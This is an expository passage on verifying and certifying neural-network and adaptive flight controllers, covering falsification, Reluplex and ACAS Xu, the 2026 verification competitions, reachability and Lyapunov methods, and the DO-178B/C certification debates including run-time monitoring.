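Engineers still combine broad tests with directed searches. In 2025, engineers at the German Aerospace Center first tested flight control laws on a grid of flight conditions, including disturbances and faults, and automatically compared each result with the requirements. They then searched for the worst combinations of operating point, disturbance and aerodynamic error, and finally ran Monte Carlo simulations. This order makes sense because the worst-case search finds dangerous combinations with little computation but does not measure how likely they are. The Monte Carlo simulations can then estimate that likelihood, as long as the failures are not too rare to appear.

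Many search tools now turn each written pass-or-fail requirement into a score that shows whether a change in inputs brings a run closer to failure. If the roll rate must stay below 200 degrees per second, a run that peaks at 150 scores 50, one that peaks at 190 scores 10, and one that peaks at 220 scores −20. In a method called falsification, the program looks for inputs that lower the score until it becomes negative. A related method, adaptive stress testing, also uses the likelihood of each disturbance to look for the most probable sequence that ends in failure. Both methods need requirements to score, which Thompson and colleagues did not have.

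Adaptive controllers have been slower to acquire common tests. Jacklin complained in 2008 that the lack of shared simulation models made the controllers hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem in *A Simulation Evaluation Suite for Robust Adaptive Quadcopter Control*, with researchers using different tasks, simulators and versions of each controller. Their open framework tests adaptive and conventional controllers for small four-rotor drones under the same wind, shifting loads, rotor faults and control delays, and can randomise the scenarios for Monte Carlo analysis. The shared simulator lets one group rerun another's failures, although a drone is much simpler than a damaged F-15.

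## Proofs about trained networks, 2010 to 2026

A directed search of simulations can find a failing run, but it cannot prove anything about the inputs it did not try. From 2010, researchers developed programs that prove a statement about every input in a range. They mostly studied networks whose weights stay fixed after training, because a program can then treat the network as a known formula. They largely left out NASA's online-learning controllers, whose formulas changed during flight.

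### Abstraction and refinement

In 2010, Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella published one of the first methods for proving properties of trained networks. It handled networks with S-shaped activation functions, which are difficult for automatic solvers. Their program replaced the curve with a coarse version, called an abstraction, by dividing the input range into pieces and keeping only the lowest and highest output for each piece. For example, when the input to the hyperbolic tangent is between 0 and 0.5, the output is between 0 and about 0.46.

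The coarse network can produce every output that the real network can, and others besides. If a solver proves that the coarse network stays within its limits, the real network does too. If the solver finds a violation, the program runs the same input through the real network. If the real network stays within its limits on that input, the coarseness caused a false alarm, so the program refines the abstraction by cutting the curve into smaller pieces and tries again.

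The method scaled only to networks of about 20 hidden neurons. With four pieces per neuron, a network of that size already has 4²⁰ (about a trillion) possible combinations, and each refinement adds more.

### Bounding and splitting

Most later tools concentrated on a simpler activation function, relu(x), which equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. It consists of two straight lines, so a solver can represent it exactly. Consider this formula, with x between −1 and 1:

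y = relu(x) − relu(x)

y is always 0, but a tool that treats the two terms as separate neurons cannot establish this immediately. Interval arithmetic bounds each term between 0 and 1, and therefore bounds y between −1 and 1.

Straight-line bounds are tighter. Over this range, relu(x) is never above (x + 1)/2 and never below x/2, so y is at most (x + 1)/2 − x/2 = 0.5 and, by symmetry, at least −0.5. The lower line could have any slope from 0 to 1, but a slope of 0 or 1 would give −1 to 1 again, so the tool has to search for a good slope.

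Splitting on the sign of x gives the exact answer, y = 0. If x is positive, both terms equal x and cancel. If x is negative, both terms are 0. In the positive case, the tool must keep the expression x, because replacing it with the interval from 0 to 1 would again give a range of −1 to 1 for y.

Modern verifiers calculate bounds, and if the bounds are too loose to settle the question, they split a neuron into two cases, one for positive input and one for negative, and calculate again. A neuron whose input has the same sign throughout the range needs no split. In the worst case, however, n neurons produce 2ⁿ cases.

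### ACAS Xu and Reluplex

The standard test case came from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises the remote pilot to turn left or right, either weakly or strongly, or to do nothing. *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, by Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, describes a lookup table that scores these five advisories at 120 million grid points. Even a reduced version takes about 2 gigabytes, which may be too much for the aircraft's computers.

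Engineers used networks here for the same reason as in Goodrich's fuel gauges. They replaced the table with 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons, and five outputs, which are scores for the possible advisories. The pilot receives the advisory with the lowest score. The 45 networks contain about 600,000 weights, while the table contained 600 million numbers.

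In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues published Reluplex, a solver that extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities. Reluplex allows a neuron's input and output to be temporarily inconsistent and repairs the inconsistencies one at a time. It splits a neuron into its two linear cases only when repeated repairs fail. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU neurons and so up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, too many to check one by one.

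One property is that "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score when the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft. Reluplex proved this and other properties for many of the networks, and found inputs that violated some of the rest. The networks had about 15 times as many hidden neurons as Pulina and Tacchella's method could handle. Individual proofs took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished.

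The same researchers proved that checking such properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed violation is easy to check, but no known method can find one quickly in every case, because a ReLU network can encode the puzzle of finding true and false values that satisfy a logical formula. For instance, with x between 0 and 1, the expression x − relu(2x − 1) is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1, so requiring it to be zero forces x to act as "false" or "true". Other neurons can then check whether these values satisfy the formula. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

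### The 2026 competition for networks

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and tools have improved greatly on the networks people actually train. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The main track had 3,373 tasks, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a violation in 1,182. It combines straight-line bounds with splitting and runs on a graphics processor.

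The tasks included 186 combinations of ACAS Xu networks and properties, each with a limit of 116 seconds. The largest network, an image classifier, had 138 million parameters. The winner's 94 percent success rate depends on which tasks the organisers included, so it does not predict how the tool would do on a new network. While preparing one benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 tasks involving image classifiers, and it failed to settle 2,994 of them within 1,000 seconds each.

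Verifiers can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for the tool in fourth place, 58 for nnenum, and one for the winner. They list none for the runner-up, Vibecheck. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months, using an AI system to write the code. An engineer can check a reported violation by running the network, but has no equally simple way to check a claim that no violation exists. The organisers therefore hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

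Many verifiers model the network using exact real numbers, but the program that runs it rounds them, so a result very close to a limit can depend on the software that evaluates it. Tiwari's proofs about adaptive controllers had the same gap between the equations and the code.

### Why the closed loop needs its own proof

Suppose a controller changes a plant's state x by u at each step:

next x = x + u

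A verifier proves that u stays between −0.5 and 0.5 whenever x is between −1 and 1. The controllers u = −0.5x and u = 0.5x both have this property, but the first halves the state at every step, so it approaches zero, while the second increases the state by half at every step.

The ACAS Xu properties have the same limitation. They concern a single advisory, whereas a collision depends on a sequence of advisories and on how the aircraft moves between them. Sydney Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, point out that human designers had chosen such properties without considering the closed loop. Working out which outputs are safe requires a model of the aircraft's motion.

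### Reachability, one control step at a time

Reachability analysis follows a whole set of states through the loop. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, applied it to ACAS Xu in these steps:

1. Start with a box of possible states, meaning a range for each variable, and the command now in force.
2. Calculate boxes that contain every state the plant can reach during the control period and at its end.
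3. Check that none of these states is a collision.
4. Bound the network's outputs for the starting box, and list every command that could have the lowest score.
5. Pair the box at the end of the period with each of those commands, and repeat.

The check has to cover the whole period. In the example, the aircraft fly at 700 and 600 feet per second, so they can approach each other at 1,300 feet per second. At that speed, the intruder could cross the entire 1,000-foot-wide collision circle between two checks a second apart.

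With five possible commands, one box could become 5²⁰ boxes, or about 95 trillion, after 20 steps. The program therefore merges nearby boxes that have the same command until no more than five remain. A merged box also covers the space between the originals, so it contains states that the aircraft may never reach.

The next step includes those extra states in its calculation, so the error can grow. In the small example, suppose u = −0.5x and x starts between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic puts u between −0.5 and 0.5, and so the next x between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps the computed range is about ±58, although the true state is within 0.001 of zero. The range would be the same for u = 0.5x, so interval arithmetic cannot distinguish a controller that steadies the plant from one that destabilises it.

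As with the two ReLU terms, the remedy is to keep track of how the variables are related. If the tool records that u equals −0.5x with an error of at most 0.01, the range shrinks to ±0.51, then ±0.265, and approaches ±0.02. Several current tools represent sets of states in ways that preserve such relationships.

Clavière and colleagues divided the intruder's possible starting positions and headings into 198,764 boxes, and split a box further if its proof failed. In about 12 days of computing, they proved the system safe for 90.3 percent of the starting states. For the other 9.7 percent, the proof may have failed because a collision was possible or only because the analysis overestimated the range of states the system could reach. Clavière and colleagues suggested that a run-time monitor could switch to another controller in those states. The proof assumed fixed speeds, equal altitudes and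 an intruder flying straight ahead.

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues used star sets, which keep linear relationships between the variables, to analyse ten encounters at equal altitude. Each began with the aircraft's position uncertain by 5,000 feet in one direction and 200 feet in the other. The tools nnenum and NNV both found all ten safe, but nnenum averaged 172 seconds per encounter and NNV about 39 hours. One reason for the difference is that nnenum approximates the aircraft's motion with a locally linear model, while NNV encloses the solutions of the nonlinear equations.

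The tools also disagreed about some advisories. In 1,000 random simulations of one encounter, the positions they computed for the same aircraft differed by 243 feet on average and by up to about 1,100 feet. The two aircraft stayed well apart in both tools' simulations, but small differences between the tools had evidently changed which way one aircraft turned. Engineers would have to show which tool, if either, matched the software on board.

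Controllers that update more often are harder to verify because each control step adds error. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) notes that raising the control frequency usually improves control but shrinks the region that existing methods can prove safe. Clavière's 20-second encounters had 20 control steps, whereas the F-15's networks would have updated 1,600 times in 20 seconds.

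ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues divide the state space into small regions and replace the network in each one with a linear formula plus an error margin. An ordinary reachability tool can then analyse the controller as if it acted continuously, rather than step by step. They tested the method on a taxiing aircraft that steers by camera, with another network generating the images. The analysis therefore covers only the images that network can generate, and a real camera may produce others.

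Reachability analysis normally shows only whether a collision is possible, however unlikely the gust needed to cause it. Sydney Katz and colleagues instead calculate an upper limit on the probability of a collision. They divide the states into cells and use a verifier to find every command the network could give in each. They assume the worst command and, for each outcome, the worst destination. Suppose a command has a 70 percent chance of leading to cells with collision probabilities of up to 0.2, and a 30 percent chance of leading to cells with probabilities of up to 0.4. The limit for that command is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.26. Unlike Zakrzewski's random tests, this calculation cannot miss a narrow failure region, but it depends on using the right probabilities for gusts and other disturbances.

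### Closed-loop results in 2026

A separate annual competition covers neural controllers connected to a plant. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools and 12 benchmarks. The table gives the time three of the tools took to complete a proof on the same hardware.

| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps a safe distance for 5 seconds | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
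| Robot avoids an obstacle, ordinary training | 412 s | 135 s | No proof |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, robust training | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Double pendulum stays within limits for 1 second | No proof | 67 s | 825 s |
| Small drone reaches a set altitude within 5 seconds | 33 s | 3,466 s | No proof |
| Spacecraft obeys a speed limit for 40 seconds | No proof | No result | No proof |

The controllers had no more than about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and the largest plants had 12 state variables. JuliaReach completed a proof for the drone after the tool's users cut the range of each of six starting values to a hundredth, which reduced the volume of starting states by a factor of a trillion. Training can also make a proof much easier. The robot's robust controller learned from sets of states instead of single points, and CORA verified it about 180 times faster.

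The spacecraft task is still unsolved, even though the spacecraft has only four state variables and behaved well in simulations. The set of states that CORA calculated grew until it was useless. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the speed limit, a nonlinear function of the spacecraft's position.

Changing how often the controller updates can also change the result. Three tools proved that a single pendulum met its requirement when the controller updated every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, modelled the same network as acting continuously and found a starting state from which the pendulum violated the requirement. A closed-loop proof therefore applies only to the update rate in the model.

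Progress has slowed on these benchmarks. In 2024, *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* described better results than the year before and speed-ups of up to ten times. In 2026, the returning tools solved essentially the same problems as in 2025, although JuliaReach became two to four times faster on several. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues point out that reachability for nonlinear differential equations is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer every such question. Faster computers will therefore not settle every remaining case.

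### Lyapunov and barrier functions checked by solvers

A Lyapunov function can show that a control loop is stable without following it step by step. If the function's value falls at every step from every state, the result holds for any length of time, and no error accumulates. A barrier function can similarly show that the loop never enters an unsafe region. Researchers can now train a network to serve as either function and use a solver to search for a state that violates the conditions.

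For the controller u = −0.5x, V can be |x|, which a small ReLU network can represent as relu(x) + relu(−x). The solver searches for a state with |x| between 0.1 and 1 at which V falls by less than 0.05 in one step. It finds none, because V halves at every step. This guarantees that a state starting at 1 comes within 0.1 of zero in at most 18 steps. The bound is valid but loose, since the state gets there in four.

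If the solver finds such a state, the designers can add it to the training data and try again. The check is difficult because a single query must now contain the controller, the function V and the plant, and cover the whole region of interest. The 2026 network competition included 12 tasks of this kind, with two to six state variables. Another benchmark concerned the stability of a small drone, but its designers had replaced the drone's equations with a ReLU network that approximates them. To apply such a proof to the drone itself, engineers would also have to bound the approximation error.

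Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, used these methods on an easier version of the spacecraft problem. They cut the controller's two hidden layers from 256 neurons each to 20, replaced the hyperbolic tangent with ReLU, reduced the starting distance from 150 metres to 5, and replaced the curved speed limit with straight-line pieces.

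They then used k-induction, which examines k consecutive steps from an arbitrary state, to prove that the spacecraft eventually docks. With a function that combines the Lyapunov and barrier conditions, they trained a provably safe controller. Several reachability methods failed even on this reduced problem. Certificates did better in this comparison, but the result still falls well short of the competition's task, in which the spacecraft starts at least 70 metres away along each axis and is controlled by the larger network.

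### The early questions, and learning in flight

For a fixed network, these tools can show what the output does between the tested points, which Schumann's sensitivity analysis left open. They do not need Zakrzewski's grid, and they should easily verify networks as small as those that stored the F-15's derivatives. But a proof, like the earlier tests, would not have revealed the wrong nozzle data. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a 2026 paper, lists the size of the networks and the limited range of properties that engineers can express as current challenges.

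These methods mostly do not cover networks that learn in flight. Clavière and colleagues state that their networks do not change while the controller runs, and the closed-loop competition also uses trained networks. In principle, a reachability tool could treat each weight as another state variable and the learning rule as part of the plant. The F-15's 23 weights would then outnumber the 12 state variables of the largest competition plants, even without counting the aircraft's own state variables. The equations would also be nonlinear, because the weights multiply the network's inputs.

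A more practical approach is to prove a property for every set of weights that the learning rule may reach. The latest version of NNV can already analyse networks whose weights vary within given ranges. In the small example, suppose u = −kx and learning may move the gain k anywhere between 0.2 and 1.8. The next state is (1 − k)x, so its size shrinks by at least 20 percent at every step, however k changes within that range. Engineers would only have to enforce the limits on k, not analyse the learning rule.

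With several state variables, checking each set of weights separately is not enough, because a loop can be stable with either of two controllers and unstable when it switches between them. The proof needs a single Lyapunov function that works for all the permitted weights, and such a function may not exist. The proof also needs a known plant. If damage reverses the control and halves its effect, the next state in the example becomes (1 + 0.5k)x, which grows for every permitted gain. Engineers could include that damage in the model beforehand, but not damage that nobody has foreseen.

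## The gap to certification, 2004 to 2026

Even a proof that covers every set of weights a network may learn helps with certification only if a regulator accepts it as evidence. DO-178B contains no special requirements for learning software, so from the mid-2000s NASA, the FAA and their contractors tried to work out how an adaptive controller could satisfy it. Some engineers thought existing methods were enough, while others wanted to rely more on mathematical analysis than on testing, or to gather part of the evidence in flight. As of early December 2026, the industry's standard for machine learning in aircraft is still a draft.

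### Six topics that learning makes harder

In 2008, Jacklin divided DO-178B into 25 topics and judged 19 of them to be no harder for adaptive software than for conventional software. A configuration management plan, for example, takes the same kind of work whether or not the software learns. The six harder topics were performance requirements, software requirements, the verification plan, the test cases, life-cycle data and the certification plan.

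Suppose an airliner has an adaptive roll damper, a controller that removes unwanted rolling. It works like the one-gain controller in the earlier stability proof:

x′ = ax + u, with u = −kx

Here x is the unwanted roll rate, and a depends on the aircraft and any damage to it. A learning rule raises the gain k whenever x is not zero.

The performance requirements for a fixed damper might include a gain margin of 6 decibels, which means the loop stays stable even if its gain doubles. A learned gain changes in flight, so the margin changes too. The requirements must also limit how badly the aircraft may behave while the damper is learning. In one of the earlier examples, the unwanted motion grew tenfold in 3 seconds before the controller brought it under control. Engineers had no accepted measure for deciding whether that was good enough.

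They must also decide whether the damper is always active or only when the pilot switches it on. Jacklin suggests that a pilot-activated system might count as an aid to the pilot and qualify for a less demanding safety category. The example is a button on the autopilot of Cirrus light aircraft that levels the wings, even from 75 degrees of roll and 50 degrees of pitch. The makers certified this function as part of the autopilot. This route would not suit a damper that has to act in the first seconds after damage, before the pilot has worked out what is wrong.

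The software requirements turn these aims into precise instructions, such as a maximum value for k. Suppose engineers assume that damage never raises a above 2, and cap k at 3. If real damage raises a to 4, the roll rate doubles every 0.7 seconds even with k at its cap, and the aircraft rolls out of control even though the code meets every requirement. According to Jacklin, incomplete or poorly defined requirements are the most common reason that software fails validation, and correcting them late means repeating the design, coding and testing.

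In the verification plan, engineers have to explain how they will show that k reaches a suitable value quickly enough. Jacklin considered this the key step, because the rest of an adaptive controller is no different from a conventional one. The two available methods were mathematical proof and simulation. Jacklin expected simulation to play a large part because DO-178B already gave credit for it. But engineers would first have to show that the simulator was accurate enough, which is especially hard for a damaged aircraft.

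A test case needs an expected result, and under DO-178B engineers should define it before they write the code. If a tester feeds the damper a roll rate of 2 degrees per second, the right command depends on what the damper has already learned. In the earlier examples, the same aircraft and learning rule ended with a gain of 2.00 after a small disturbance and 2.41 after a larger one, so the correct command would be −4.0 in the first case and −4.8 in the second. The tester could accept any command within a range, but someone would have to justify the range.

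Life-cycle data are the records of how developers produced the software. Jacklin describes engineers who try a controller in a desktop simulator, change it until it works, then document only the final version. For the damper, they might try several learning speeds and keep one. A regulator could use the discarded values to see how close the chosen speed is to one that fails, but the engineers would not have recorded them.

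The remaining document is the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, in which the developer explains how the project will satisfy the guidance. It is harder to write because it depends on the other topics and because design and test procedures for adaptive systems are not well established.

Jacklin also raises a problem with backup computers. DO-178B advises developers of critical software to consider redundant systems that calculate the same result in different ways. Two dampers with different learning rules might settle at gains of 2.00 and 2.41, so their commands would differ by about 20 percent even though both controlled the roll well. A comparison that allowed a difference of only 10 percent would report a fault.

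### Could existing methods be enough?

Jacklin reports that some developers disagreed with this analysis and thought they could satisfy every DO-178B guideline with their usual methods. The paper cites a July 2005 talk at a NASA and FAA software conference, in which V. Santhanam asked whether adaptive flight control software could meet the requirements of level A, the strictest level. Jacklin answers that developers can certainly write all the required documents, but DO-178B has no measure of whether a plan for testing a learning controller is adequate. The FAA and the engineer representing it on the project had to judge that without an approved adaptive controller for comparison.

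The developers have a good case about the code, because existing methods can show that the program follows the damper's learning rule correctly. The rule specifies each change to k exactly. If k is 2, x is 0.1, the adaptation gain is 100 and the time step is 0.01 seconds, the program must change k to 2.01. A tester can check that result and many others like it, and the rule is short enough to review line by line.

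An adaptive controller could satisfy DO-178B completely and still be dangerous. DO-178B covers software and assumes that the separate system safety process has already supplied correct requirements, but whether the controller's adaptation rule keeps the aircraft safe also depends on the aircraft. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether the problem belongs to software assurance or to system safety.

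John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, took the opposite view to the developers in *A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems* (2006). He pointed out that DO-178B calls for a complete specification, whereas designers of adaptive systems deliberately leave some behaviour for the system to learn in flight. He concluded that they need an alternative means of compliance. The learning rule specifies only the program and not how the aircraft will respond, although a developer could argue that it is a complete specification.

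The approval process allows an alternative. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* explains that regulators certify software only as part of a complete aircraft or engine. The regulator decides which rules and special conditions apply, and the manufacturer then proposes how to comply with them. The difficulty for an adaptive controller is finding a proposal that both sides can judge.

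### The FAA's study of a learning controller

The FAA published its study of the problem in April 2016, but the analysis was about three years old by then. A draft by Wilkinson and colleagues is dated May 2013, and the three Honeywell engineers among them published a version for NASA the following month. They were writing less than two years after DO-178C appeared, and before most of today's tools for proving properties of networks existed.

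NASA's Langley Research Center carried out the first phase, a survey of adaptive methods. For the second phase, Honeywell chose a single type of controller because adaptive systems were too varied to assess together. In this design, the system keeps estimating the aircraft's properties, but the controller uses the new values only after a trigger, such as a pilot's command or a detected failure. Wilkinson and colleagues excluded pre-trained networks and gain scheduling. They also excluded programs that rewrite their own code, which looked extremely difficult to model. No commercial aircraft used the chosen type of controller, although Boeing was using adaptive control in production guided bombs.

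They identify two obstacles to testing a neural network controller that learns. The learned parameters can take infinitely many values, even within a limited range, so engineers cannot check that the controller meets its requirements for every value. Testers also struggle to say what output to expect, because they cannot observe the exact state the controller has reached through learning.

The first obstacle also arises in programs that do not learn. An altitude reading, for example, can take any value within a range, so testers divide the range into parts that the program treats alike. They have no established way to do the same for learned weights.

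The second obstacle is real because engineers have no way of knowing beforehand which learned values will arise and whether the aircraft will be safe with each of them. But "unobservable" is too strong. A flight computer stores its weights, so engineers can record them, load them into a test computer and calculate the correct output. Wilkinson and colleagues say that their example controller is deterministic once its starting conditions, including the learned values, are fully defined.

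### Five safety objectives

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that software checks alone cannot make an adaptive controller safe. Engineers must first restrict what the whole system may do, then use the software process to show that the code enforces those restrictions. The table lists the five objectives they propose alongside NASA's experience with the second F-15 design.

| Objective | Suggested methods | Experience on the F-15 |
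|---|---|---|
| Learning is stable and converges, as shown during development | Stability proof, stated assumptions, limits on weights and learning time | The attempted stability proof was inconclusive |
| Learning remains stable and convergent in flight | Confidence tool, limits on inputs and weights, monitors with recovery logic | The floating limiter disengaged the networks 14 times |
| The adaptive system takes control only when appropriate | Health monitoring and confidence measures | The pilot engaged the networks by hand after approval from the ground |
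| Engaging or disengaging causes no dangerous disturbance | Gradual changeover, learning before engagement | Control faded back to the conventional system over one second |
| The system does not learn from noise or drift from a good solution | Dead bands, learning only when the data are informative | Dead zones kept the network from correcting a roll oscillation |

The F-15 team had already used many of the suggested methods, so the list was practical. The trouble with the dead zones showed that the objectives can conflict. Learning before engagement avoids the need to shake the controls deliberately, but what the network has learned about a healthy aircraft may be wrong just after damage.

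The second objective is the hardest to meet in an emergency, because it requires a safe way to recover when learning fails. The survey phase distinguishes two uses of adaptation. If a system adjusts a parameter only to save fuel, for instance, engineers can set a safe range for it and reset it to the middle whenever the estimate falls outside. If the system reshapes the controller after a failure, engineers may be unable to set safe limits or provide any backup.

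For example, the damper's gain may lie between 0 and 3, so the middle value is 1.5. If damage has raised a to 2, the roll rate grows at this gain, so the aircraft would be unstable under the fallback. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that in such cases safety may depend entirely on analysis completed before the flight.

### From testing to analysis

The main recommendation is to use mathematical models and proofs to provide much of the evidence that developers normally get from tests. Engineers would write the requirements as mathematical statements, prove that a model of the system satisfies them, and use the model to choose tests and predict their results. They would still use simulation, inspection and flight tests.

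This helps with the problem of expected outputs. For the damper, the earlier Lyapunov calculation shows that the roll rate stays below 0.23 if a is between 0 and 2, the starting roll rate is no more than 0.1, the starting gain is zero and the adaptation gain is 100. Testers can start from those conditions, vary a, and reject the controller if the roll rate reaches 0.23, without having to predict the exact gain or command in every run. The proof covers the values of a between the tested ones, and the tests can show whether the real program behaves like the equations.

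The model has to match the way the program runs. For a digital controller, Wilkinson and colleagues recommend equations that advance in steps. In the continuous equation with a equal to 0, any positive gain makes the roll rate die away. But if the damper updates ten times a second with a gain of 25, each update reverses the roll rate and increases its size by 50 percent.

DO-178C already accommodates much of this approach, because its supplements cover formal methods and model-based development. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore expected no major change to the regulations. They acknowledged that some necessary tools were missing, including ones to show that the final machine code met its requirements and ran within its time limit, and they listed two techniques that did not yet exist.

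One was a way to divide learned states into equivalence classes, groups that behave alike, so that a few tests can represent each group. This is easy for a damper with a delay of 0.05 seconds and *a* equal to 1, because the loop is stable when *k* is between 1 and about 31 and unstable outside that range. Engineers can test a few gains in each region, particularly near the boundaries. But the boundaries move when damage changes *a*, and the F-15's controller had 23 weights instead of one gain. Its stable region would have a complicated shape in 23 dimensions, which engineers could not find by reading the code.

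The other missing technique was a measure of how much of the learned state space the checks had covered. Code coverage doesn't measure this, because the same few lines run whatever the weights are. Even splitting the range of each of the F-15's 23 weights in half would give 8.4 million combinations, and simulating each one for a minute in real time would take 16 years. Covering every combination of three weights, as NASA Ames did with its simulation inputs, would require fewer simulations but would be an incomplete measure.

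Later proof tools that check a whole range of weights at once reduce the need for both techniques, but engineers still have to choose the ranges.

### Three objectives in practice

Wilkinson and colleagues reviewed the objectives of DO-178B and DO-178C to identify which would be harder to meet for their controller. They lacked the resources to finish, but the parts they completed show how the general problems affect particular tasks.

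One objective is for the source code to be accurate and consistent, which includes finding its longest running time. This is difficult if the amount of calculation depends on what the system has learned. The dynamic cell structure in the first F-15 design, for example, could keep adding nodes. The proposed solution is to limit memory and running time, monitor both in flight, and use formal analysis to check that the code enforces the limits. This keeps the computer on schedule, but a network that has reached its limit can no longer add a node where one is needed.

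Another objective is to have correct test procedures, including the expected results. The tests must cover a controller that is still learning as well as one that has finished. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest using formal methods to generate the test cases and calculate the expected results. If the mathematical model is wrong, the test and its expected result may contain the same mistake, so flight tests and independent data are still necessary.

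For structural coverage, they propose tools that prove properties of every path through the program. They say these tools would still not satisfy MC/DC, the strictest coverage rule, or measure coverage of the learned states. The structural coverage objective therefore remained open even with the recommended methods.

Jacklin marked traceability, source code and tool qualification as no harder for adaptive software, whereas Wilkinson and colleagues found difficulties with all three. Jacklin considered whether developers could produce the required item, while Wilkinson and colleagues considered whether it would prove what a regulator wanted to know. For instance, a developer can easily link a requirement to a line in the learning rule, but the link does not show that the system will never learn an unwanted behaviour.

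Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues carried out a wider survey for NASA, *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (2015). They grouped the intelligent and adaptive algorithms proposed for civil aviation and identified the certification gaps for each kind. Unlike Wilkinson and colleagues, they also considered software that makes decisions normally left to pilots. The FAA study's approach would be harder to apply to such software, because engineers have equations for an aircraft's motion but not for every situation that requires a pilot's judgement.

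### Gathering evidence in flight

In *Runtime Certification*, Rushby (2008) proposed completing part of an aircraft's certification in flight. Rushby argued that ordinary methods had become so effective that accidents seldom happened under conditions engineers had anticipated. Adaptive control was meant for unanticipated conditions, where evidence gathered before the flight might not apply.

The proposal starts with an assurance case, a safety case extended to other critical properties such as security. Rushby observes that standards such as DO-178B specify the evidence but leave much of the argument implicit. For example, it is unclear whether MC/DC results are meant to show that the tests are thorough, that the requirements are good, or that the program contains no unintended functions.

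An explicit argument can take the form of a theorem that a system with this design meets its safety requirement if certain assumptions hold. Software can then monitor both the assumptions and the requirement in flight. For the damper, the assumption is that a is no more than 2, and the requirement is that the roll rate stays below 0.23.

Suppose the roll rate is 0.1, the damper commands −0.05, and the roll rate is changing by 0.25 per second. Rearranging the aircraft's equation gives:

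a = (x′ − u)/x = (0.25 + 0.05)/0.1 = 3

The roll rate is still well below its limit, but the assumption is false and the proof no longer applies. When *a* is 3, the calculated bound on the roll rate is about 0.32. Monitoring the assumption therefore gives an earlier warning than monitoring the roll rate alone. With real sensors, though, the estimate of *a* would be unreliable whenever the roll rate was small.

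Rushby uses accidents and incidents to show what monitors should look for. On an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005, two engines stopped although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the one judged healthier was in control. It calculated the right pump commands, but a fault kept it from sending them. The backup did not take over because the computers had not both reported a failure.

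The requirements were faulty, so monitoring whether the software met them would not have helped. Rushby suggests monitoring a property of the whole fuel system, such as whether the pumps have run at least once in the past hour. Similarly, a monitor that checks only whether a neural controller follows its learning rule could miss that the rule is dangerous, whereas a monitor of the aircraft's roll rate would detect its effect.

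Systems cannot monitor every assumption directly. In August 2005 a Boeing 777 near Perth pitched violently after the computer that supplied its motion data restarted. The restart procedure assumed that no more than one accelerometer was faulty, but two were. Rushby notes that systems cannot always tell which components have failed. As a further safeguard, they could compare the software's behaviour in flight with its behaviour during testing. This comparison would suit fixed software better than a learning network, which is supposed to behave differently after damage.

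A monitor can also make an emergency worse. In May 1997, the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a loss of control when their displays went blank. The display system had treated a roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible and reset itself, but the aircraft was rolling that fast. Damage can produce equally unusual readings, so a monitor designed around normal flight might shut down the adaptive controller just when the pilot needs it.

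Rushby did not want run-time checks to replace certification before flight. The proposal shares the main weakness of run-time assurance, which is that detecting a problem is useful only if the aircraft has a safe response. An aircraft can often switch to another sensor or computer when one fails, but it has no backup for a missing piece of wing. Wilkinson and colleagues adopted run-time monitoring in their second objective. This was sensible as an additional layer of protection, but it did not answer their own concern that a damaged aircraft might have no controller to fall back on.

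### The standards effort after 2016

Some of the same people continued the work in a wider industry effort by the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI), a research cooperative. Contributors to its *AFE 87 Final Report* (2020) included engineers from the FAA, NASA, Honeywell, Embraer, Saab and Thales. Among them were Zakrzewski, who had developed the grid and random tests for fuel-gauging networks, and Kurt Woodham of NASA, an author of the FAA's 2016 study.

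The European aviation safety agency, EASA, worked with the Swiss company Daedalean on an early study of machine learning in aircraft. Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft* reports that the study defined a framework called "learning assurance". The name reflects that, when a developer trains a network beforehand, engineers now need to check the process that produces its weights as carefully as the program that later runs them.

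SAE International and EUROCAE, the American and European bodies that publish many aviation standards, formed a joint committee on AI in 2019. The committee first had to identify gaps in existing standards. SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) described these gaps and what a new standard would need. A common vocabulary followed in December 2024.

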